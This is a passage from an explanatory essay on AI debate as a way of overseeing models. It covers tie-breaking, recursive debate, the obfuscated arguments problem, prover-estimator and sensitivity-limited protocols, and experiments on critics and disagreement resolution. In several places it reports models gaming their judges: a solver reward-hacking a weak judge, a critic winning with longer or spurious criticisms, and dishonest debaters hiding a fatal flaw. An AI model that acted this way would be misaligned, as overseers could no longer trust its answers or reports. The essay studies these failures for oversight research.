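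Demski replied that identical answers give no training signal. This matters more when the answers are bad, and because both debaters are usually the same neural network, they may agree on bad answers early in training, when the developer most wants them to keep searching. One remedy is to award ties to the first debater, so that the second can't gain by copying. But if the first debater has already given the best answer, the second debater's best option is a plausible falsehood. A judge who knows this will tend to trust whoever answered first. In an imaginary debate Demski wrote to illustrate the danger, the first debater gives the sum of a long list of numbers and refuses to justify it, because the judge already trusts the first debater more.

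Demski argued that pushing both debaters apart without favouring either doesn't help, because it moves both away from the best answer, and then both are probably wrong. The harm depends on the question. At the factory, a second debater who has to differ from 50 can say 51, which is off by only one defect and would still win 48 per cent of the time. In the car accident, there may be no answer that close to "the brakes and the speed together", so a debater who can't repeat it may have to blame the brakes alone or the speed alone.

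Kosoy argued that a tie wouldn't stop the search, because it earns zero on a scale from −1 to 1 and a learning algorithm could still gain by trying other answers. But Kosoy conceded that debaters with the same answer have no incentive to find holes in each other's case, and so may learn less. Irving and colleagues had described a cycle that could result. Both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. Then one of them starts lying and wins for a while. They suggest training debaters against opponents from earlier stages of training, which sometimes prevents such cycles but isn't guaranteed to.

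Judges can also become complacent. Kosoy pointed out that if the answers are usually good, a judge may get used to giving high scores and stop checking the arguments. In a yes-or-no debate with assigned sides, she can't know beforehand which side is right, so she has more reason to stay alert. Demski agreed that assigning sides would basically solve the training problem, but he passed on Misha Yagudin's objection that the answer to a complex question is too often something like "it depends" or "both are wrong". Assigned sides would give the debaters something to argue about but would bring back the problem that free choice was meant to solve.

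Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, suggested that if nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in the time that was left. In his view, the open research question is basically what the judge should infer when two conflicting answers are both defensible in this sense. A debate between 20 and 80 at the factory could easily end this way, since each debater can point to real defects that fit its figure.

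### Ways to keep the debaters apart

Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, thought that ordinary machine-learning techniques could handle cases where both debaters give the same answer. The simplest is resampling: if both debaters say 50, the developer discards the pair and draws new answers, or moves on to another question. A person or an automated model can check whether two answers are the same. If nearly all pairs match, Shah said, training is probably finished.

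Discarding pairs of identical answers needn't drive the debaters away from the middle. If 50 is the judge's median, it still beats any other number more than half the time in the pairs that remain, so the reward still favours it. Demski objected to what the developer loses. A developer who moves to a new question learns nothing wherever the debaters agree, and agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right. A developer who stays with the same question might need many draws to get two different answers, and training might remove the randomness that makes the answers differ, because most random changes make an answer much worse.

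To avoid needing so many repeated draws, Shah proposed importance sampling. The developer chooses pairs of answers that differ, then weights each result by how likely the model was to produce that pair. Rare disagreements then get more debates without counting for more than they should. Shah also suggested an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied answers. The developer would reduce it gradually, so that early in training a debater would get some reward for trying 45 or 55 when its opponent says 50, but by the end only winning would count. Demski accepted that some version of this would probably work.

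In the same discussion, Demski described a more radical idea from Scott Garrabrant. The two debaters answer different questions, and the judge decides which debater made the better case. They can't give the same answer, and the judge doesn't need to work out whether their answers conflict. Shah replied that two answers to the same question are easier to compare.

Kosoy's own repair uses four agents. Two of them, A1 and A2, give answers and then leave. The other two, B1 and B2, debate those answers. A coin toss decides which of A1 and A2 is the proponent and which is the opponent, and only A1 and A2 see the result. At the end, the judge assigns probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ to the answers of A1 and A2.

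| Agent | Reward if A1 is the proponent | Reward if A2 is the proponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | *p*₁ | −*p*₂ |
| A2 | −*p*₁ | *p*₂ |
| B1 | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | *p*₁ − *p*₂ |
| B2 | *p*₂ − *p*₁ | *p*₂ − *p*₁ |

The proponent does best by giving the answer the judge will find most credible, which may lie between the two sides. The opponent gains only by lowering the judge's confidence in the proponent's answer, so it has no reason to repeat that answer and some reason to offer a tempting alternative. B1 and B2 may inspect each other's internal workings but not those of A1 and A2, so they can't prove to the judge which answer came from the proponent, and she has to consider both answers on their merits.

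Under this scheme, someone can always defend 50, and someone else has a reason to oppose it. But the proponent still aims for the answer the judge will end up believing, so the scheme doesn't help if that answer is 70. It also gives her no way to compare two bad answers, which are likely early in training. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that choosing between two wrong answers in a way that pushes the model in the right direction is "a little bit underexplored". The speaker thinks the problem can probably be solved with enough people and computing power.

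Some later training experiments avoided identical answers by not letting debaters choose their answers freely. Kenton and colleagues (2026) describe one in which debaters argued about two-option questions and had to defend the wrong option half the time. In another, a critic attacked a solver's mathematics. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

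### Open debates between two listed answers

In the open debates that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024, only one debater, called the protagonist, defended its preferred answer. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model now several generations old, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. The study used 128 questions from each of nine sets.

The protagonist had the correct answer to 88 per cent of questions about an article that the judge couldn't see, 84 per cent of those without an article, and 71 per cent of those with images. A judge who always accepted the protagonist's answer would have been right just as often, so an opponent is most useful when the protagonist is wrong.

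Kenton and colleagues compared open debate with open consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Consultants convinced the judges about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. In open debate, the judges were much better at rejecting a wrong answer, though slightly worse at accepting a right one. Overall, judges were more accurate with a consultant on questions about an article, while on the other questions the strongest judge did about equally well with either. For training, the researchers care most about whether a weak judge notices a stronger model's mistakes, and debate had a clear advantage on that measure.

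But the choice was still between two listed answers, and the protagonist didn't make it during a debate. The experimenters reused their assigned-answer debates and labelled as protagonist whichever debater's assigned side matched the model's own answer. The debaters therefore couldn't look for a third answer, move towards the judge's likely estimate, or agree. Kenton and colleagues suggest future work in which debaters choose freely and could both defend the same answer. They also didn't train the models on the verdicts, so the experiment couldn't show which answers the reward would encourage.

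More freedom might help debaters when a question is ambiguous. The researchers read twelve debates that the strongest judge got wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it in a way that suited its answer. If the other debater had been free to choose its answer, it could have opened by separating the two meanings and answering each.

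*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers asked each model which position it preferred to defend on subjective questions, instead of assigning one. These questions have no answer key, so we can't tell from the models' choices whether debaters free to choose will find a correct answer in the middle.

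## The view that each claim should be tried separately

When two debaters defend different answers, both can be wrong. A single-claim debate avoids this because the judge rules on a single answer, and that answer can lie between two extremes. At the factory whose inspection test catches 50 of 100 known defects, Alice might claim that the test catches between 45 and 55. Bob only has to deny this, so exactly one debater is right.

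The developer can therefore assign the sides by tossing a coin without making both debaters argue for something false. Demski's worry about debaters who give the same answer doesn't arise either, since there is only one answer to argue about. But the developer may learn little if the judge rejects the claim. If the judge rejects "between 45 and 55", for example, the true figure could be as close as 44 or as far off as 4.

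### Finding a number by halving

When the answer lies on a scale, a developer can get around this by choosing the claims herself. Suppose the test catches 55 defects, but she doesn't know the figure at first. She holds four debates, each about a number near the middle of the remaining range.

| Claim | Correct verdict | Range left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test catches more than 50 | True | 51 to 100 |
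| The test catches more than 75 | False | 51 to 75 |
| The test catches more than 62 | False | 51 to 62 |
| The test catches more than 56 | False | 51 to 56 |

Four debates narrow a range of 100 to about 6, and three more would give the exact number.

The judge has no more to decide in the first debate than in a debate between 20 and 80, since both depend on whether the true figure is above or below 50. But after the debate between 20 and 80 the developer records "80", which is wrong, whereas after the first she records "more than 50", which is right.

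Mistakes add up, though. If each verdict is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right about 66 per cent of the time, and all seven only 48 per cent. Holding three debates on each question and taking the majority verdict would raise the figure for four questions to 89 per cent, but would require twelve debates. Repetition wouldn't correct a consistent bias, such as too much faith in the test's manufacturer.

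The 66 per cent makes the method look worse than it is, because the most likely mistakes also produce the smallest errors. If the true figure is 55, the judge is more likely to be wrong about "more than 50" than about "more than 75", because 50 is closer to the truth. If the judge wrongly rejects "more than 50" and gets everything else right, the developer gets a range of 45 to 50, which misses the truth by 5. If the judge instead wrongly accepts "more than 75", again with no other mistakes, the range is 76 to 82, which misses by 21. After one wrong verdict, correct verdicts move the range next to the number the judge got wrong, so the final error is about the distance from that number to the truth.

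### Answers with conditions or several parts

Other in-between answers need to be divided differently. "The medicine is safe" is false if the medicine harms children, but a developer who records only that verdict may keep the medicine from adults who need it. She can hold one debate about adults and another about children, then combine the two verdicts. If each verdict is independently right 90 per cent of the time, the combined answer is right 81 per cent of the time.

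The same method works for the car that left the road. The judge hears one debate about whether the car would have made the bend with sound brakes, and another about whether it would have made it at a lower speed. The answer to both is yes, so the crash took both faulty brakes and too much speed, an explanation neither witness gave. "Were the brakes to blame?" would be a worse question, because one judge might take it to mean "partly to blame" and another "entirely to blame".

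Even the flatmates' thermostat gives the debaters something to argue about, such as whether both flatmates could sleep at 20 degrees.

Trying each claim separately requires someone to know where to divide the question. If a medicine harms people with weak kidneys, whatever their age, separate debates about adults and children won't show that the harm depends on kidney function.

### Recursive debate

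A claim about what a car would have done with better brakes may still be too hard for the judge. In a recursive debate, the debaters keep dividing the part they dispute until she can check it. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a version they developed at OpenAI in late 2019. They had people debate puzzles from a physics book, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Informal debates didn't work reliably, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

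Under the team's later rules, each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and may object to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of their own argument, or challenge it. The next round is about one challenged objection. When the debaters reach a fixed depth, or have no challenged objections left, the judge decides the last round, and the winner of that round wins the whole debate.

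In one of the team's examples, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. The dishonest debater's case includes the claim that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater says there are four, so they debate that claim next. The dishonest debater then claims that there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the honest debater says there is only one. The judge has to check only the numbers from 6 to 10, where the only prime is 7. Correcting that count reduces the earlier ones to four primes up to 10 and eight up to 20.

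However, "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, there are two primes, but then the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. To stop a debater from switching between the two meanings, the rules let the honest debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since. In the example, the copy answers that 5 is not included, so the honest debater attacks the count. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the double counting.

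Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to decide whether a claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it, which lets her choose an in-between answer. If Alice claims that the medicine is safe and Bob objects that it harms children, the judge can prefer the conditional answer that the medicine is safe except for children. They also tell her to assume that one debater is completely honest. This assumption is reasonable when one debater makes a claim and the other denies it, but it would mislead a judge who heard one debater answer 20 and the other 80 when the truth was 50.

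Some claims aren't clearly true or false. In the online discussion of the write-up, a reader gave the example "Are viruses alive?", which has no right answer until someone defines "alive". The team had run into a similar problem with some of its physics puzzles, where a second answer turned out to be quite defensible. It hoped to solve this by changing the set-up until only one answer was correct. That makes for a cleaner experiment, but "it depends on what you mean" may be the best answer to a user's question.

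This kind of debate can save the judge a lot of effort. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a yes-or-no question that a computer could settle in *s* simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge then has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million steps. This works only if Bob can find the wrong step.

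### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and that they had no fix. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a huge number made by multiplying two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but neither can factor it. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can't tell which. Each time he picks a range, she divides it again, and he will almost certainly end up looking at numbers that aren't factors.

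Barnes and colleagues had found the same difficulty with counting. Suppose a factory has records of a million parts, and the debaters know how many parts are faulty but can count only about 1,000 records reliably at a time. Alice claims there are eight more faulty parts than there are. She halves the records ten times, which makes 1,024 batches, and overstates the count by one in eight of them. If Bob has to guess which half to pursue each time, he reaches one of those eight batches less than 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct count in the batch he reaches and decides for Alice.

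### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose letting Bob say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of requiring him to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into smaller ones.
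3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If Bob's new probabilities don't fit his earlier one, Alice gains reward if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses reward if she got it backwards. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

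Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 90 per cent, but his probabilities for the smaller claims imply only 60. If Alice said that 90 was too high, she gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a factor that grows each round. Because of this factor, an honest Alice who catches Bob late gains more than she lost earlier. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random yes or no, where the chance of yes is Bob's first probability. She therefore has an incentive to give the answer that a well-informed Bob thinks likely.

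Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can give the main claim no chance of being true and each smaller claim a 90 per cent chance. These estimates are consistent if he also says that exactly one of the ten is false. He can then beat Alice's argument without finding its flaw, because whichever smaller claim she chooses is probably true, so his estimate for it is off by only 10 points and she gains very little.

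The authors prove that Bob can always find good enough estimates without much more computing power than Alice, provided she divides each claim into only a few parts. But an honest Alice now has a harder job, because Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. She needs a stable argument. An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of changing, the main claim has at most a chance ρε of changing. If Alice has no such argument, she may lose even when she is right. A dishonest Alice still can't expect to win, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting true claims.

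The paper's first version defined stability in a way that broke its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, provided Bob can adapt to whatever strategy Alice has settled on.

### A simpler protocol with the same limit

Those three researchers and one of the original authors have since designed a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and marks each true or false. Her marks must support the main claim under a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand. Bob then calculates how sensitive her argument is to wrong marks. If the sensitivity is above a set limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, using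 weights from the same calculation, and they repeat the process on that claim. At the end, a person checks one small claim, and Alice wins if she marked it correctly.

Suppose Alice says that most papers in a field support a certain assumption, and marks two-thirds of them as supporting it. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have wrongly marked at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. A paper picked at random from her two-thirds then has at least a one-in-four chance of being wrongly marked, so the sensitivity is 4. If she had marked only 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong mark could overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

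With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three levels of division, Bob catches a false claim at least one time in 64. This rate is low, but the developer can repeat the debate, and checking everything would mean reading nearly a million small claims if Alice made 99 at each level. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on people's judgements and uses no information about how they reach them. They also prove that, for every question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers.

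The sensitivity limit restricts how precisely debaters can establish an in-between number. Suppose the inspection test catches 55 of 100 defects, and Alice supports "more than 50" by marking each defect as caught or missed. If the claim were false, at least five of her 55 "caught" marks would be wrong, so checking one of them at random would find an error about one time in eleven. Her argument has a sensitivity of 11, so with a limit of 4 she would lose even though she is right. She could still show that the test catches more than 41 defects and no more than 66. To get a narrower range, the developer has to allow more sensitive arguments and run more debates, unless Alice has another way to support her claim.

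Answers with many conditions have a similar problem. If Alice claims that twenty conditions all hold, a single false condition makes her wrong, so the sensitivity is 20. The developer could try each condition in a separate debate, but if each verdict independently had a 90 per cent chance of being right, all twenty would be right only 12 per cent of the time.

### What Bob's probabilities mean

In a prover-estimator debate, Bob uses probabilities to express doubt about a claim, not a middle value, just as a judge does with credences. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice marks claims only as true or false, and the probabilities only determine which claim Bob checks. In both protocols, a middle value must be stated in the claim itself.

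By asking a judge for probabilities on several claims, a developer can tell whether she believes in a middle value or is unsure which of two extremes is true. The two judges described earlier both split their credence evenly between 20 and 80, one because she knew the figure was 50 and the other because she didn't know which machine the factory had. If the developer instead asks whether the figure is more than 40 and whether it is more than 60, the first judge will give 100 per cent and 0 per cent, while the second will give 50 per cent to both claims.

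### Two experiments with a single answer

Nobody has tested either protocol's full guarantees on real models, but two experiments from 2026 used a simpler form of single-claim debate, with a proposer, a critic and a weaker model as judge.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps the judge label answers correctly, compared with consultancy. They didn't train the models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

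| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are small enough to be chance, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points. The critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. This happened only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

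In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems and criticise solutions, while a smaller model judged it and was not trained. For comparison, they trained the solver with the same judge but no critic, and with an answer key in place of the judge.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
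| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Later in training, with the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the solver exploited it faster, but an extra round of debate made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful during training than Elasky and colleagues found them to be outside it.

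The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but the researchers acknowledge that it can keep a critic from explaining a subtle point. That could matter when the right answer lies in between, because the fault in a flat yes or no may take some explaining.

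In both experiments the solver chose its own answer, so the rules allowed one between the two sides. But the tasks had no partly right answers. A program passed its tests or failed them, a logic puzzle had one correct grid, and a mathematics problem had one final answer. The experiments are good evidence that a critic can help a weak judge assess a single answer, but they don't show how the judge would treat a conditional one.

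### Someone has to think of the answer

The main objection to single-claim debate is that the judge can accept an in-between answer only if someone proposes it. After two sound debates about the car accident, she may reject both "the brakes alone" and "the speed alone" without reaching the combined explanation. Halving doesn't help here, and a developer who could list all the possible explanations might not need the debate.

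The best reply is that Alice can propose the answer instead of the developer, and she knows more than anyone else involved. If she earns reward when her answer survives Bob's criticism, she has a reason to look for one that will, wherever it lies. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose from slightly under 67 per cent to nearly 75, even though nobody gave it a list of answers. Bob's criticism can also help Alice improve her answer. If she blames a car crash on the brakes alone and Bob shows that the car would have made the bend at a lower speed, she can propose in a later debate that the brakes and the speed together caused the crash.

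This reply is convincing as long as Alice can't win by making a vaguer claim. The claim "The test catches between 10 and 90 defects" is true, so Bob can't refute it, but it is nearly useless. To prevent this, a developer can fix the width of the range in advance, or tell the judge to consider helpfulness as well as accuracy, as Barnes and colleagues did.

Training may also fail to find the right proposal. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters ever learning it. In their mathematical model, the debaters have to work out the judge's standards from her verdicts. The researchers construct cases in which opposed debaters can't learn to give the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many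 more wrong answers. Their model allows only two possible answers to each question, so Alice always has the right one available to try, whereas in the car example she has to think of it first.

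## The view that debaters should be allowed to revise and agree

In a single-claim debate, someone has to think of an in-between answer before the judge can accept it. Two people who each know part of the truth can often find one by talking. If the witnesses to the car accident compared notes, they might agree that the accident took both the worn brakes and the speed. If Alice and Bob pooled their samples of the factory's defects, they could tell the judge that the test caught 25 out of 50 defects, or half.

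Debate gives debaters little reason to revise their answers or agree. Each gains only when the other loses, and under the 2018 rules a debater who switches answers loses. Some researchers therefore want to replace the contest with a discussion in which both sides try to get the answer right.

### Settling a dispute instead of winning it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that debaters learn to persuade the judge, which doesn't always help her find the truth. This matters more when the judge is weaker, because she may be unable to tell a sophisticated lie from a good argument. Their alternative draws on human mediation, where a third party helps two people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it, and on "double crux", a technique in which two people look for the point their disagreement depends on. The experts then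 work through the disagreement themselves, and the judge only has to check the result.

A little algebra shows when this should work. Suppose one of two experts starts with the right answer. After discussion, they agree on it in a share *T* of cases, agree on a wrong answer in a share *W*, and still disagree in the remaining share *D*. The judge accepts whatever they agree on, and when they disagree she picks the right side with probability *q*. Her accuracy is then:

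*T* + *qD*

In a debate the experts never agree, so the judge's accuracy is *q*. If *q* is the same in both cases, discussion beats debate whenever *T*/(*T* + *W*) is greater than *q*, meaning that the experts' agreements are right more often than the judge's own choices would be. A judge who can't follow the arguments at all is right half the time, a rate the experts' agreements can easily exceed. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result for sufficiently weak judges, provided the experts' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right.

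### Disagreement resolution, turn by turn

Their protocol, called disagreement resolution, works as follows.

1. Two expert models separately answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning in four or five steps. They go on only if their answers differ.
2. Each expert reads the other's reasoning and lists every point of conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each point, it says which side has the stronger argument, or calls it a tie.
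3. Each expert keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. Otherwise the experts repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to five turns in all.
5. A weaker model, the judge, reads both final positions and chooses an answer. It may reject an answer that both experts accept.

The experts move at the same time, so each can adopt the other's answer on the same turn. If that happens, they swap sides and still disagree.

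One question asks which of five listed numbers is the correct intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose 6, but its working, 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, doesn't contain a 6 and leaves out one of the 7s. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Once the dispute comes down to whether each sum uses all four numbers, a judge can settle it by counting. Disagreement resolution produced the right answer, but so did an ordinary debate.

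### What the experiment found

Jiang and colleagues collected 620 disagreements from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of very hard questions. They used two pairs of experts, with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, as the judges. They kept only cases in which exactly one expert had started with the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the question sets and judges.

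| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Independent advice from both experts | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better expert alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

One of the two experts was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin between them would have scored 50 per cent. Debate did no better, so the judges evidently couldn't use an argument between two experts on questions this hard. This doesn't show that debate is useless in general, since Elasky and colleagues found that a critic raised some judges' scores by 14 points or more.

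Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of twelve comparisons. But on average, a developer who knew which expert was better would have got slightly better results by trusting that expert and skipping the discussion. With GPT-4o and Claude, independent advice also did better than discussion, mainly because of the results on Humanity's Last Exam.

A follow-up test is more favourable to disagreement resolution. The researchers chose questions that each expert initially got right about half the time, so neither could score much above 50 per cent alone. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59 per cent on these questions and beat debate in eleven of twelve comparisons. The experts were therefore doing more than deferring to the stronger one.

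The benefit also depended on the judge, as expected from the algebra. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with disagreement resolution than with debate. Stronger judges scored about 3 points higher with debate.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The experts agreed in 607 of the 619 discussions that ran to completion, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of those. It could reject a bad agreement but almost never did, so nearly all its mistakes were cases where the experts had agreed on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. One expert in each pair had started with the right answer, so agreeing on a wrong one meant that expert had been persuaded to give it up.

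This happened most on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude started with the right answer to 64 per cent of the questions on which it and GPT-4o disagreed. After the two models discussed those questions, the judges were right only about 38 per cent of the time.

Jiang and colleagues report how often each expert kept or changed right and wrong answers. From those figures, we can calculate how likely each expert was to change its answer on a given turn.

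| Expert | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

An ideal expert would have 0 per cent in the first column and 100 per cent in the second. GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether its answer was right or wrong. Kimi K2 best distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it still kept a wrong answer about half the time.

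The experts' stated confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers counted "high" confidence as 75 per cent and measured the squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An expert that always said "high" would have an error of about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The real experts' errors were between 0.07 and 0.14 when right, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when wrong. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the experts were well calibrated when they moved towards the truth and badly calibrated when they moved away from it. A simpler reading is that the experts sounded fairly confident whether they were right or wrong. If so, the condition in the researchers' proof doesn't hold.

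### Do models concede when they should?

A model that is trying to win seems to have the opposite fault. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 three-round debates on policy questions between ten AI models. After each speech, the model that wrote it privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case, to 83.3 per cent after the last. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75 per cent chance of winning, though only one could win.

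A model may have good reason to expect to beat a different model, so the researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself. Average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent during the debate. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, confidence rose from 50 to 57.1 per cent. People may not be much better at the start. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 per cent on average.

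These debaters had to defend assigned sides, and they were predicting that they would win, not saying what they believed. A lawyer can expect to win a case that she thinks is weak. The study therefore doesn't show that a model would refuse to admit a mistake even if the rules allowed it to. But it suggests that a developer can't rely on debaters to notice when they are losing and concede.

The two studies suggest that a model's willingness to concede depends heavily on its instructions. Models told to win grew more confident as they met opposition, while GPT-4o debaters told to find the truth together abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones. Finer adjustments to the instructions don't seem to fix this. When Jiang and colleagues told one expert to seek agreement, or to resist it, the number of correct answers changed by at most one out of 126. The models in both studies are now old,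 and newer ones may judge better when to concede.

### The assumption that the experts are honest

Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. That seems right if both experts are dishonest, but not if only one is. In a debate, an honest Alice gains by exposing Bob's lie to the judge, whereas in disagreement resolution Bob only has to persuade Alice, because the judge will almost certainly accept what they agree on.

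The researchers also didn't train any models, so their results don't show what the experts would learn from the verdicts. If a developer rewarded both experts for agreeing, they could earn the reward by agreeing on any answer. Rewarding them only when the judge accepts their answer would hardly be safer, because the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreements. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward in 2018 for much the same reason.

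### Two answers in, two answers out

Even honest experts cannot use disagreement resolution to reach an answer between their starting positions, because on each turn an expert may only keep its own answer or adopt the other's. If Alice starts with 20 and Bob with 80, they can agree on 20 or 80, but not on 50. If the right answer is 50, their agreement may leave the developer worse off than a debate would, because she hears that both experts accept a wrong figure.

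The researchers' instructions to the models were looser than this formal rule. An expert could choose any option on the question's list, so experts who began with A and B could both have moved to C. An in-between answer could win this way if the question writer had listed it. But in this experiment one expert always started with the right answer, so moving to a third option was always a mistake.

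The rule would be easy to relax by letting Alice and Bob write any answer they like on each turn and ending the discussion when their answers match. They could then pool their samples and agree on 50. But the evidence on agreement traps would still apply, and experts with more answers to choose from have more ways to agree on a wrong one.

### Cooperation without agreement

Experts can also help each other without having to agree. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of discussion between AI models. In competitive debate, each model tries to win. In consensus-seeking debate, the models revise their answers until they agree. In collaborative debate, which the researchers designed, each model defends its answer but must also credit the other's strongest point, quote its evidence, and name one way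 its own argument might fail. The judge then reads everything, including any remaining disagreements.

The main task was to say whether an answer from GPT-4 contained a mistake. About 62 per cent of the 420 answers did. The researchers scored each method out of 100 using F2, which rewards finding real mistakes and avoiding false alarms but gives more weight to the first. These are the averages over six pairs of models.

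| Method | Average F2 |
| --- | --- |
| Competitive debate | 52.7 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 80.8 |
| Better model alone | 82.0 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.4 |

Collaborative debate was far ahead of competitive debate but only slightly ahead of the better model working alone. When both debaters were copies of the same model, a single model working alone did better on average. Using two models seems to help mainly when they make different mistakes.

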